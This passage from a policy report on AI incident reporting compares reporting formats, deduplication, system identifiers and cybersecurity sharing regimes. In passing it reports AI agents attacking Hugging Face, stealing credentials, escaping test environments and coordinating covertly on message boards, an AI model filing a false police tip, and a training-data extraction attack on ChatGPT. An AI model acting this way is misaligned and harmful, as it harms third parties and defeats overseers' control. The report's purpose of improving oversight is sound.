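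The argument for letting several taxonomies coexist is right in principle, but it depends on editors finishing the labelling. None of AIID's taxonomies covers the whole database. If editors labelled the causes of 500 incidents in a database of 1,000, and the harms of the other 500, each set of labels would be useful alone, but nobody could use them to find out which causes lead to which harms.

Taxonomies also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy written before the transformer (the design behind today's language models). If editors revise the categories, they have to relabel old incidents before they can compare them with new ones.

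The two also overlap when a law attaches consequences to categories. Like a taxonomy, the Commission's list of serious incidents sorts events by type of harm, but the type also determines how quickly the provider must report. If two regulators sorted the same event differently, they would impose different deadlines.

A single record can classify an event under several legal definitions. A database could have one field for whether the event was a serious incident under EU law and another for whether it was a control incident under the US agencies' definition. The Hugging Face intrusion could be "unclear" in one and "yes" in the other without contradiction. But counts made under different definitions can't be combined into a single total, and a figure such as "500 AI incidents this year" is hard to interpret unless the definition is given. A good format should therefore record the facts that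 the definitions depend on, such as whether anyone suffered harm and whether anyone instructed the system, and keep each legal classification in its own field.

### One incident in three formats

An invented case shows how well a report written for one database fits others. An Irish software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, built on another company's language model. On February 1, 2028, an update makes the tool rank people with career breaks too low. Recruiters at a Dutch employer accept the rankings without checking them, and 340 applicants, mostly women, lose their chance of an interview. The employer notices on March 9 and tells the software company, which restores the old version that day. On March 14, the software company concludes that it has to report the incident.

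The crosswalk table below shows where each fact would go in each format. "Match" means the format has a field for the fact. "Partly" means the nearest field captures only some of the fact, has a slightly different meaning or is much broader. "None" means the fact would fit only in a general description, if anywhere. CSET proposes components of a form rather than a finished one, so its scores are rougher.

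| Fact | OECD | Commission, high-risk | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasted from February 1 to March 9 | Partly: first date only | Match | Partly |
| Detected on March 9 | None | Match | Partly |
| Happened in the Netherlands | Match | Partly: implied by the authority's name | Partly |
| Name and version of the tool | Match | Match | Match |
| Another company's model underneath | Partly | None | Match |
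| Harm to fundamental rights | Match | Match | Match |
| 340 applicants affected | Match | Partly: counts users | Match |
| Mostly women | Partly | None | Partly |
| The update caused it | Match | Match | Match |
| Recruiters didn't check | Match | Partly | Partly |
| Company restored the old version | Match | Match | None |
| Company knew on March 14 that it had to report | None | Match | None |
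| **Match / partly / none** | **7 / 3 / 2** | **7 / 3 / 2** | **5 / 5 / 2** |

The OECD and Commission formats get the same score, but of the seven facts each captures, only four match: the tool's name and version, the type of harm, the cause and the repair. Matching the cause still takes human judgement, because the OECD uses categories and the Commission uses free text. In its draft guidance, the Commission says that incident monitoring under the AI Act seeks to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible. The types of harm match fairly well, but the dates and the people affected don't.

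Suppose the company fills in the Commission's form and an editor translates it into the OECD format. The editor has to write a title and find supporting material, because the OECD requires both and the Commission's form has no field for either. The OECD format has a field for only one of the dates, February 1. If a second regulator translates the OECD record back into the Commission's format, the fields for the end date, the detection date and March 14 will be blank, so the regulator can't tell whether the company met its 15-day deadline.

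Translating an OECD record into the Commission's form can create errors as well as gaps. Suppose the OECD record lists 340 affected stakeholders and has a tick beside "overreliance". The nearest field in the Commission's form is the number of users affected, so a hurried clerk or a simple program might enter 340 there. Because the tool's users are recruiters, the new record would wrongly describe 340 harmed recruiters. The tick would become a sentence about root causes, which a program translating the record back would have to interpret to restore the tick.

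A blank field is less dangerous than one filled with a mismatched value, because everyone can see that something is missing. A crosswalk should therefore label "users affected" and "stakeholders affected" as related fields with different meanings, and leave the target field empty when there's no true equivalent. Each database should also keep the original report beside its translation, since storage is cheap and a lost date can't be recovered from the category that replaced it.

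### Duplicates, and what counts as one incident

The authorities and public databases could easily receive several reports of the hiring case, from the software company, the employer, a rejected applicant and a newspaper. Unless someone links these reports, they will look like four separate failures.

AIID keeps one record for each incident and attaches every article about it to that record as a report. Human editors decide which incident a new report belongs to. Matching can be hard because reports of the same event may give different figures. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reported that 54 workers received treatment, and another that 24 went to hospital. A program that matched reports by casualty figures would treat these as two incidents.

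Russo and colleagues tried to automate the matching of reports to incidents, using AIID's October 2024 data on 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They turned the title and text of each report and incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranked the incidents by how close their numbers were to the report's. They trained the models on three quarters of the reports, tuned them on an eighth and tested them on the remaining 475.

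The best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the 475 test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search. With titles alone, the model's figure fell to 77.2%, so the full text matters a lot. Long descriptions did slightly worse than short ones.

These results are strong evidence that a model can help an editor, but weaker evidence that it can replace one. Every report in the test had a correct match in the database, so the study didn't test whether a model can recognize a new incident. A real system has to do that constantly, and a ranking always produces a top suggestion, however poor. The test was probably also easier than a live database, because the study seems to have divided the data by report, so the model would often have trained on other articles about the same event.

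Russo and colleagues also trained the model on growing batches of reports in chronological order, and describe the improvement as consistent. Top-three accuracy rose from 92.1% with the first batch to 95.3% with all five, but it fell to 88.3% at the third. All of these results come from reports that are mostly public. A confidential filing full of version numbers may share little language with a news story about a rejected applicant, so linking regulators' files to AIID would need to be tested separately.

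Wrongly merging two incidents also does more harm than missing a duplicate. A missed duplicate makes the total one too high until somebody corrects it, but when an editor merges two separate incidents, the second one disappears, perhaps along with a victim's complaint. Linking reports is safer than merging them because anyone can undo a link.

Linking still requires a rule for what counts as one incident. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed in May and August 2026 could be 20 incidents, two episodes or one failure. Existing systems offer several rules:

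- AIID has a category for "variants", events with similar causes, harms and systems to an incident already on file.
- Providers of general-purpose models can group similar incidents in one report to the EU, act legal explains, if they meet the deadline for the earliest.
- Under rules that the European Commission (2025) wrote for banks and other financial firms, one report can cover all the firms in a member state that a supplier's failure has affected.
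- In the recitals to those rules, the European Commission also wants the forms to handle recurring incidents, since several of them may together count as a major one.

The rule for financial firms would suit AI well, because many businesses rely on the same few suppliers. If the faulty hiring tool had 40 customers, a regulator would learn more from one report listing all 40 employers than from 40 reports that each described an isolated problem. But grouping can hide the scale of a problem. A sensible compromise would give each affected organization its own event record and link those records to one record for the shared failure. The database could then publish both numbers, 40 events and one failure.

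Reports also need to be flexible enough for incidents with several systems, since one event may belong to two failures. The Commission's draft template has the same single-system focus that Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticize in its guidance. The OECD has a tick box for interaction between AI systems but leaves the details to a short answer. Sidhu and colleagues' approach is better because the reporter fills in the system section separately for each system.

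### Why a model name doesn't identify a system

A shared failure is only visible if the reports identify the system in the same way. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a model's name isn't enough. A database entry that gave only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would lump OpenAI's test, which ran without certain safeguards, with incidents in which those safeguards were on. The unreleased research model may have had no name that outsiders could search for.

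Names can be misleading for ordinary products too. The hiring tool kept its name when its behaviour changed on February 1. Two employers can run the same version with different instructions, access to different software tools and different amounts of human review. If the underlying language model caused the problem, products with different names may have the same problem.

The Commission's draft relies on product identifiers. The EU registration number is a good one where it exists, because it's unique. Serial and batch numbers work better for robots than for websites and other software that a company updates for all its customers at once.

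A usable identifier would probably need several layers:

- the developer and the exact version of the model
- the product built on it, and that product's version
- the settings at the time, including safeguards, tools and permissions
- the organization running it

Layers would let someone investigating the language model find every product that uses it, and let someone investigating one employer ignore the rest. They are less tidy than a single code for the whole combination, but that code would change with any small change in the settings, and related incidents would no longer match. Part of the scheme already exists in finance, where the form in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation (EU)* (2024) includes an identification code for the company that submits the report. Cybersecurity has had public identifiers for software vulnerabilities for years, but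 an AI system can cause an incident without anyone having found a specific vulnerability in it.

Most outsiders can't supply these details. A rejected applicant may know only the employer's name and the date of the rejection. That can be enough if the developer keeps a dated record of every change. In their monitoring guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping such a record of model updates, changes to safeguards and changes in which tools a system can use. The developer could then look up which version was running that day and later add the identifier, which would otherwise stay blank.

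### A short first report or a long one

There is a good case for a long initial form. People forget details, busy companies may never send the follow-up, and a regulator that receives full technical details at the start can spot a pattern sooner. If 100 companies file short reports and 40 never send the causes, the remaining 60 may not be typical, because the companies with the most embarrassing causes have the most reason to withhold them.

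However, a company often knows little in the first few days. If a form had required the model's name, Hugging Face would have had to guess or wait four more days until OpenAI found the connection. An early guess can do lasting harm if other databases copy it but not the correction.

European regulators already prefer reporting in stages. The Commission's high-risk template distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports, and lets a company conclude in the final report that the incident wasn't reportable. Providers of general-purpose models must state what information is missing from an initial report, and, according to act legal, the level of detail must match the severity. Banks can include information before it is due if they already have it. This removes a common objection to short forms, because banks can still send more than the minimum.

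Reporting in stages only works if readers can tell which stage a report belongs to. According to act legal, the general-purpose template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The first field on the financial form is the type of submission. Sidhu and colleagues want the receiving body to give each initial report an ID, which the company then quotes in every update.

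On balance, a short core with compulsory updates is the better design. It could consist of:

- the report's ID and stage, and the date of the next update
- who is reporting, and how to reach them
- what the system visibly did, and whether it's still happening
- when the incident began and when someone detected it
- where it happened
- the system, as far as the reporter can identify it
- who suffered harm, with users and non-users counted separately
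- which authorities already know, and the IDs of any related reports

Reporters should be able to mark any fact as estimated or unknown. Causes belong in the updates, though a company that already strongly suspects a cause should be free to include it in the first report. Updates should add to the record without erasing earlier versions. In the Hugging Face case, the victim didn't know the attacker's identity for several days. That is useful information, and an editor who replaced "unknown" with "OpenAI" would delete it.

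This design still depends on someone chasing companies for overdue updates. The Commission's draft already has a field for the next report's date, so a computer can at least list the companies that are late.

### Turning a format into a standard

A common format would be easier to adopt if a standards body maintained it. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) divide AI governance into laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. They find that in most jurisdictions AI incident reporting lacks legal mandates, standard taxonomies, systematic procedures and certification. Laws have since advanced, at least in Europe and a few US states, but it is still useful to distinguish a law that requires a report from a standard that defines its fields.

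The international standards that Agarwal and Nene list cover subjects related to AI incident reporting. ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies for technical standards, publish ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organization and ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk. The example from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) covers how to grade the intelligence of network management. Sidhu and colleagues also draw on ISO/IEC 27035-1, on information security incidents. A company that followed all four standards would still have to choose between the OECD's date field and the Commission's.

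Contributors to the OECD's framework included experts from CEN-CENELEC, which develops European standards, and from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Perset and colleagues want more collaboration with standards bodies and encourage national authorities to test the framework in practice.

Governments can also agree on a form directly. The European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026) describes how EU member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency adopted common templates for cyber incidents in May 2026. So 27 countries can agree on shared fields when companies push hard enough for less paperwork. For AI incidents, it would be most valuable to agree first on fields for dates, affected people and system identifiers, because an editor can add a missing category years later but usually can't recover a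 missing version number.

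## How cybersecurity identifies, routes and shares reports

Security teams have used shared identifiers for software flaws since 1999, and they later added common formats for describing attacks. They handle the two separately. Vulnerability reports describe weaknesses that someone could exploit, while threat reports describe what attackers are doing. The AI equivalents are flaw reports and incident reports.

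### From a flaw to a patch

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular file-transfer program lets strangers read other people's files. The report would usually travel like this:

1. The researcher tells the vendor privately, and they agree on a date for publication. Ninety days is a common limit.
2. An authorized organization gives the flaw a CVE identifier (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which consists of the letters CVE, the year and a serial number. Hundreds of organizations can do this, and many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products.
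3. The vendor writes a patch and usually releases it on the day the flaw becomes public.
4. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the flaw in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It may also "enrich" the entry, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) explains means adding a description, a severity score and the affected software configurations.
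5. Customers' scanning tools compare that list with the software they have installed. The severity score, from 0 to 10, helps staff decide what to patch first.

A software flaw's identifier lets a vendor, a customer and a journalist confirm that they mean the same flaw, even if they disagree about how bad it is or who is to blame, because the identifier covers neither question. AI developers, regulators and incident databases share no such identifier.

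CVE depends heavily on one government contract. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the program, warned on April 15, 2025, that its contract would expire the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then extended it for 11 months. The program never stopped assigning numbers, but governments and vendors around the world saw how much they relied on one agency's budget. A shared identifier for AI incidents should probably have several funders from the start.

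The NVD has had a longer-lasting problem, a backlog that began in early 2024. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still couldn't clear the backlog. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025.

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It still lists them all, but it prioritizes those that meet certain criteria. These include flaws that CISA has catalogued as exploited by attackers, which NIST aims to enrich within a day, SecurityWeek reports. NIST moved the backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and lets users ask for an entry to be enriched.

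It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organization that submitted the flaw had already provided one. This avoids duplicate work, but that organization is often the vendor, which has a reason to give flaws in its own products low scores.

If the operators of an AI incident database promise expert analysis of every report, they could easily end up with the same backlog. AIID's partly finished labels are an early sign of this problem. It would be safer to list each report as soon as it arrives, have reporters supply the basic fields, and reserve expert analysis for cases where someone was hurt or the same failure keeps recurring.

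### From an attack to a warning

A bank that discovers its staff have received emails with a link to malicious software can tell FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information sharing and analysis center. An ISAC is a membership body that collects threat reports from companies in one sector and warns the other members. In 1998, the US government began encouraging sectors to set up ISACs.

Two technical standards let the center and its members automate most of the sharing instead of relying on email. STIX, a language for describing threats, covers the semantic level of interoperability. It represents the bank's report as a set of linked objects: one for the web address, one for the malicious software and, if known, one for the attacker. TAXII, a method for moving those objects between computers, covers the technical level. Another bank's system can check a TAXII server for new objects and block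 the address minutes later.

The bank also has to tell recipients how far they can pass the warning on. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of incident response teams called FIRST maintains:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
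| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels would work for AI reports with almost no changes. They are less precise than a contract, but simple enough for a tired engineer to apply correctly.

Automated sharing of attack indicators might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery of the link. If Hugging Face had shared the attackers' network addresses in a standard format, and OpenAI had automatically compared them with its test-run logs, the companies might have made the connection within hours. This would have worked only if the logs covered the agents' route to the internet. It would also have been an unusual use of shared indicators, which companies normally use to detect incoming attacks rather than to check their own systems' outbound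 traffic.

### How much companies share

Automated Indicator Sharing, a free US government service, sends threat indicators directly between computers. These are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious website. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the service mainly shares indicators from government agencies, although companies can contribute.

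The volume has also been unstable. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency stopped contributing. The figure is weak evidence about sharing inside ISACs, and a count of indicators is a poor measure of value, since one timely warning can be more useful than a large number of outdated addresses. But the fall suggests that a working format and a free channel aren't enough to get companies to contribute.

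One reason is that companies can receive indicators without sharing any. The U.S. Code does not let federal agencies use the 2015 Act to make a company's access to indicators conditional on sharing its own. That keeps the scheme voluntary and lets small companies with nothing to offer still get warnings, but it also leaves larger companies with little reason to spend staff time on reports that mostly help others. Private groups can be stricter. For example, the Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members, mostly security companies, to contribute.

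### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies also hesitate to share because they worry about the legal consequences. The 2015 Act (often called CISA 2015, though it's separate from the agency) was meant to remove several of those worries:

- **Lawsuits.** The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss claims against a company for sharing or receiving indicators or defensive measures in line with the Act.
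- **Antitrust.** Competitors can exchange indicators, or help each other investigate and stop an attack, without breaking competition law, under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*.
- **Public-records requests.** Agencies must withhold shared indicators from the public. The U.S. Code leaves them no discretion about this.
- **Secrets.** A company that gives indicators to the federal government doesn't lose trade secret protection or legal privilege by doing so.
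- **Regulators.** Agencies generally can't use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them.

To receive these protections, a company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and protect the information against unauthorized access. Before sharing, it must remove any information it knows to be personal and not directly related to the threat, either by reviewing the material or by using software. Recipients must respect lawful restrictions that the sender places on further use, which probably gives a Traffic Light label some legal weight. A company that shares electronically with the federal government generally has to use a Department of Homeland Security channel, which automatically passes the information to other agencies.

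The protection from lawsuits covers only the act of sharing. If a bank loses customers' data and sends the attackers' addresses to an ISAC, a customer can't sue over the message but may still sue over the lost data. The Act doesn't require anyone to share, or to warn others after receiving an indicator.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and has since renewed it only for short periods:

| Date | What happened |
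|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The Act expires |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress extends it to January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expires again |
| February 3, 2026 | A new law renews it to September 30, 2026, and covers the earlier gap retroactively |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moves the expiry to December 11, 2026 |

These dates come from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) also reports two lapses.

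In early December 2026, the Act was days from expiring. The House had passed a defense bill whose Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations were asking Congress to keep that section, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). On December 3, Senate leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a package that might include the defense bill, but said negotiations were continuing, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026).

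According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, has blocked a long renewal, insisting that it also ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute has little to do with threat indicators. An AI reporting law with an expiry date could also be held up over unrelated demands.

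Companies could still share information during the lapses, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) advised that the Act's protections wouldn't apply to new exchanges. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might become less willing to share. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is only one person's view, and the Alliance's members had already committed to sharing. Legal protection probably matters more for recruiting newcomers than for keeping existing members, and almost everyone would be a newcomer to sharing reports of AI incidents.

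It's also unclear how much of an AI incident the Act covers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need, but would like them updated to cover attacks such as distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its outputs. Section 1706 would add a definition of AI.

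For the Hugging Face intrusion, the addresses and techniques the agents used would probably count as indicators. OpenAI's explanation of why its staff had missed earlier warnings probably wouldn't, although other developers could learn more from it. Anthropic's false police tip is even harder to fit in, because the model didn't attack a computer system.

### Attempts to merge overlapping duties

Besides sharing information voluntarily, companies have to file reports, often several for one attack. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber incident reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies. It recommended a common definition of a reportable incident, common deadlines and a model form. The count provided a shared description of the problem, but agencies didn't have to follow the recommendations.

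The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would require companies in 16 sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes an exception for companies that report to another federal agency with which CISA has an information-sharing agreement. The exception could spare companies from reporting twice, but only once the agencies have signed these agreements.

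More than four years after CIRCIA became law, nobody has had to file a report under it. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, less paperwork and a better fit with other federal rules. CISA sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that it was still under review on November 11. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The text is not yet public, so nobody outside government can check this.

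CIRCIA would require the company that suffers an incident to report it, while California's and New York's AI laws require the developer to report. If the CIRCIA rule had been in force in July and Hugging Face had been large enough to fall under it, Hugging Face might have had to report the intrusion to CISA, because attackers had compromised its production systems. CIRCIA would not have required OpenAI to report what its agents did to another company. A regulator with only the CIRCIA report would therefore have only Hugging Face's account of the incident.

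In the meantime, CISA has improved its existing reporting form. Since November 9, 2026, the form's questions about what attackers did have used the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. CISA hopes this will help it recognize connections between reports that look unrelated. Only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA for now, so the form will improve the quality of reports more than it increases their number.

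In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, published FIRE (Format for Incident Reporting Exchange), a machine-readable set of common fields for reporting cyber and other operational incidents. Regulators can adopt all of it, adopt part of it or map their own forms to it, and they keep their own thresholds and deadlines. That flexibility probably made agreement possible, but it limits the benefit to banks. A bank in four countries could report the same fields to each regulator and still have four deadlines to meet. The savings for banks also depend on how many regulators adopt the format.

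The European Commission went further in November 2025 and proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run. A company would file once, and the system would send the report to each authority that needs it. The proposal covers reports under five sets of EU rules, including those on cybersecurity, personal data and financial firms, but not the AI Act. The entry point would build on a platform that ENISA was already preparing for reports of software vulnerabilities. It is still only a proposal, but EU countries took a smaller step in May 2026 when they adopted common templates for cyber incidents.

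The effort to settle scope, deadlines and agency relationships in a single CIRCIA rule stalled, while smaller projects that changed only the report fields are finished. AI regulators could also start with the fields, which they will need whatever they decide about deadlines.

### Extensions to AI

Several groups have copied parts of this system for AI. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is the closest to CVE. It gives each entry an identifier and sorts failures under security, ethics and performance. A chatbot that gives worse answers in one dialect could therefore have an entry, although no attacker is involved and CVE would not cover it. AVID also separates general vulnerabilities from reports of specific examples, which helps with the counting problem. However, vendors and regulators don't have to use its identifiers, which are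 useful for linking records only if most records include them.

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, launched in 2024, works more like an ISAC. Organizations submit incidents confidentially, and MITRE shares anonymized versions with a trusted group of contributors. The scheme builds on ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which is modelled on ATT&CK. Confidentiality should make organizations more candid, but outsiders can't easily tell how many incidents the members exchange or whether the reports lead to fixes.

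The US government also plans an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Its July 2025 AI Action Plan made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for the center, which would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. A center that covers only security threats would exclude harms that don't involve an attack, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. In August 2026, members of an Nvidia-led industry alliance proposed SAFE, a confidential exchange for AI incidents and near misses.

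NIST is looking beyond cybersecurity in its plans for AI incident response, which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one guide to cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. It also wants to examine what AI incident reports should contain and set up a community where organizations can exchange lessons, but none of these plans has a deadline.

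Outside researchers often find AI flaws before anyone is harmed, and in at least one case disclosure has worked as it does for software. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

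Most researchers can't rely on such a smooth process. Longpre and others (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that developers' disclosure programs tend to cover narrow security problems, and that researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats for testing a model. They propose three changes:

- Researchers would send standard flaw reports, with the system version and enough detail to reproduce the problem, and follow agreed rules of good conduct.
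- Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, and promise not to punish researchers who follow those rules.
- A coordination center would pass each report to everyone it affects.

The third proposal matters most for linking databases. A flaw in a file-transfer program normally belongs to one vendor, but a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on its competitors' models too. If a researcher tells only the first company, the others remain exposed, but publishing the flaw would also alert potential attackers. A center could warn the developers privately and give them one identifier for the flaw. Bommasani and colleagues also support safe harbours for outside evaluators. Protecting a researcher who finds a flaw is easier to justify than protecting the company whose product caused harm, because the researcher usually hasn't hurt anyone.

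### Agent misbehaviour has no patch

These practices may fit AI agents badly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so defenders have no fixed signature to look for. Krell concludes that the industry needs a new channel for such failures, and thinks near misses would be the most valuable reports to share through it.

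A CVE entry is a poor model for reporting many AI incidents. If an agent escapes because one company misconfigured its test environment, a public identifier for the flaw would help hardly anyone, because no other company runs that environment. Retraining might make the model less likely to try to escape again, but no developer can ship an update that provably removes the tendency.

That objection is weaker than it seems, partly because most agent incidents include some ordinary security problems. In July, Hugging Face could replace the credentials that the agents had stolen, and OpenAI could close the routes the agents had used to reach the internet. Those repairs are as definite as any patch. Even where the underlying flaw remains, companies can make it harder to exploit. Nasr and colleagues pointed out that stopping ChatGPT from repeating a word forever would block their attack without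 removing the memorized text from the model. This partial fix was still useful, and other developers could test their own models for the same weakness.

Security teams also stopped relying on signatures alone years ago, because attackers can change a web address or a file in seconds. ATT&CK describes attackers' behaviour, such as stealing a password and using it to move to another machine, which changes much more slowly. Agent behaviour can also recur. OpenAI's agents used improvised message boards in both May and July, and a rule flagging messages between supposedly isolated agents would apply to both cases, whatever the messages contained.

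Randomness is a more serious problem, but testers can measure it. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at about 300 runs. A useful report would therefore give a rate and the test conditions, for example "3 escapes in 300 runs, with web access and without the usual safeguards". If the developer repeated the test after a repair and saw no escapes in 300 new runs, it could be fairly confident that the rate was now below about 1%.

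If a company runs an agent a million times a month, a 1% escape rate could still mean 10,000 escapes a month, so testing for serious failures requires far more runs. The calculation also assumes the runs are independent. The 700 agents that joined the July attack were in contact with one another, so they are closer to one trial than to 700. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it's being tested.

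A catalogue for agents should therefore look more like ATT&CK than CVE. Each entry would describe a recurring behaviour, the barrier it got past, how often it occurred and under what conditions, and which measures reduced it. If the barrier was a software product that other companies use, the entry could link to a CVE number, and the vendor could patch the product.

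## Choosing who receives reports and who passes them on

A company with an incident to report may have to tell several authorities, as well as anyone the incident affected. Governments can leave the company to contact each of them, or they can give part of that job to someone else. There are four basic arrangements:

- With separate filing, the company sends a report to each authority that requires one.
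- With one central agency, the company reports only to that agency, which keeps the file and decides what to do about it.
- With a reporting hub, the company also files once, but the hub passes the report to every authority entitled to it, and those authorities decide what to do.
- In a federated system, each body collects reports and keeps its own database, but all of them follow common rules for format and exchange.

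AI developers now mostly have to file separate incident reports. The rules in Europe, California and New York each name a different recipient, and none of those recipients has to pass a report to the others.

### What a hub saves and what it risks

Suppose six developers each have to report to five authorities. Without a hub, they need 6 × 5 = 30 links, where a link means a form, an account and some understanding of what the recipient may do with the report. With a hub, they need 6 + 5 = 11. A seventh developer would add five links without a hub and one with it. A hub isn't always worth building, because a single developer reporting to five authorities would need six links with a hub and five without one.

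A system with a central agency needs 6 links, but the other four bodies learn about incidents only if the agency tells them. A federated system in which each developer files with one body and every pair of bodies is connected needs 16 links, 6 for filing and 10 between the bodies.

| Arrangement | Links | If one body goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filing | 30 | The other four still receive reports |
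| Central agency | 6 | If it's the agency, nobody receives reports |
| Hub | 11 | If it's the hub, nobody receives reports |
| Federated system | 16 | Its own developers must wait or file elsewhere; the other bodies carry on |

The figure of 30 is a maximum, because few developers have to report to every authority. Some links also take more work than others. If the five authorities use different forms, somebody at the hub has to convert each report from one form to another, which introduces errors.

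A hub is a single point of failure. If each link failed 1% of the time, independently of the others, a developer filing separately with five authorities would reach none of them about once in ten billion attempts. A developer filing through a hub would reach none of them about once in a hundred attempts, because its link to the hub would be down. Real failures are less independent than this, but the difference would still be large. A backup address for urgent reports would remove most of this risk with little effort.

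Attackers are a harder problem, because a hub that stores every developer's unrepaired weaknesses would be among the most valuable targets in the field. Its operator could keep only each report's sender, recipients and date, and forward the rest encrypted. But then nobody at the hub could notice that three developers had reported the same failure.

A dispute over control is also likely, because whoever decides which authorities are entitled to a report can leave out a rival agency or send it the report late. Governments that share a hub would need to agree in advance on a public list of who receives what and a log that each recipient can check. The proposed European entry point for cyber incidents, which ENISA would run, would need such rules.

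Reporting hubs work in other fields. The US Coast Guard runs the National Response Center, a single contact point for events such as chemical spills and railroad accidents, and its staff pass each report to the responsible agencies. Those agencies all belong to one government, so they can agree more easily than AI regulators on two continents could.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, an open-source prototype that appeared in July 2026. It lets anyone report a flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system and routes that single report to everyone who needs it. At launch, it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Building the software is probably easier than recruiting recipients, since a hub is useful only once they have promised to read the reports.

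A hub might have helped with the Hugging Face intrusion. On July 16, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. A hub with every large developer on its list could have asked all of them that day to check their own test runs. OpenAI found the connection four days later.

### Seven design choices

The four arrangements describe only the route a report takes. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The last column applies these dimensions to the hypothetical hospital tool that underrates chest pain in women.

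| Dimension | Options | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Find out why the tool failed, or penalize whoever is responsible |
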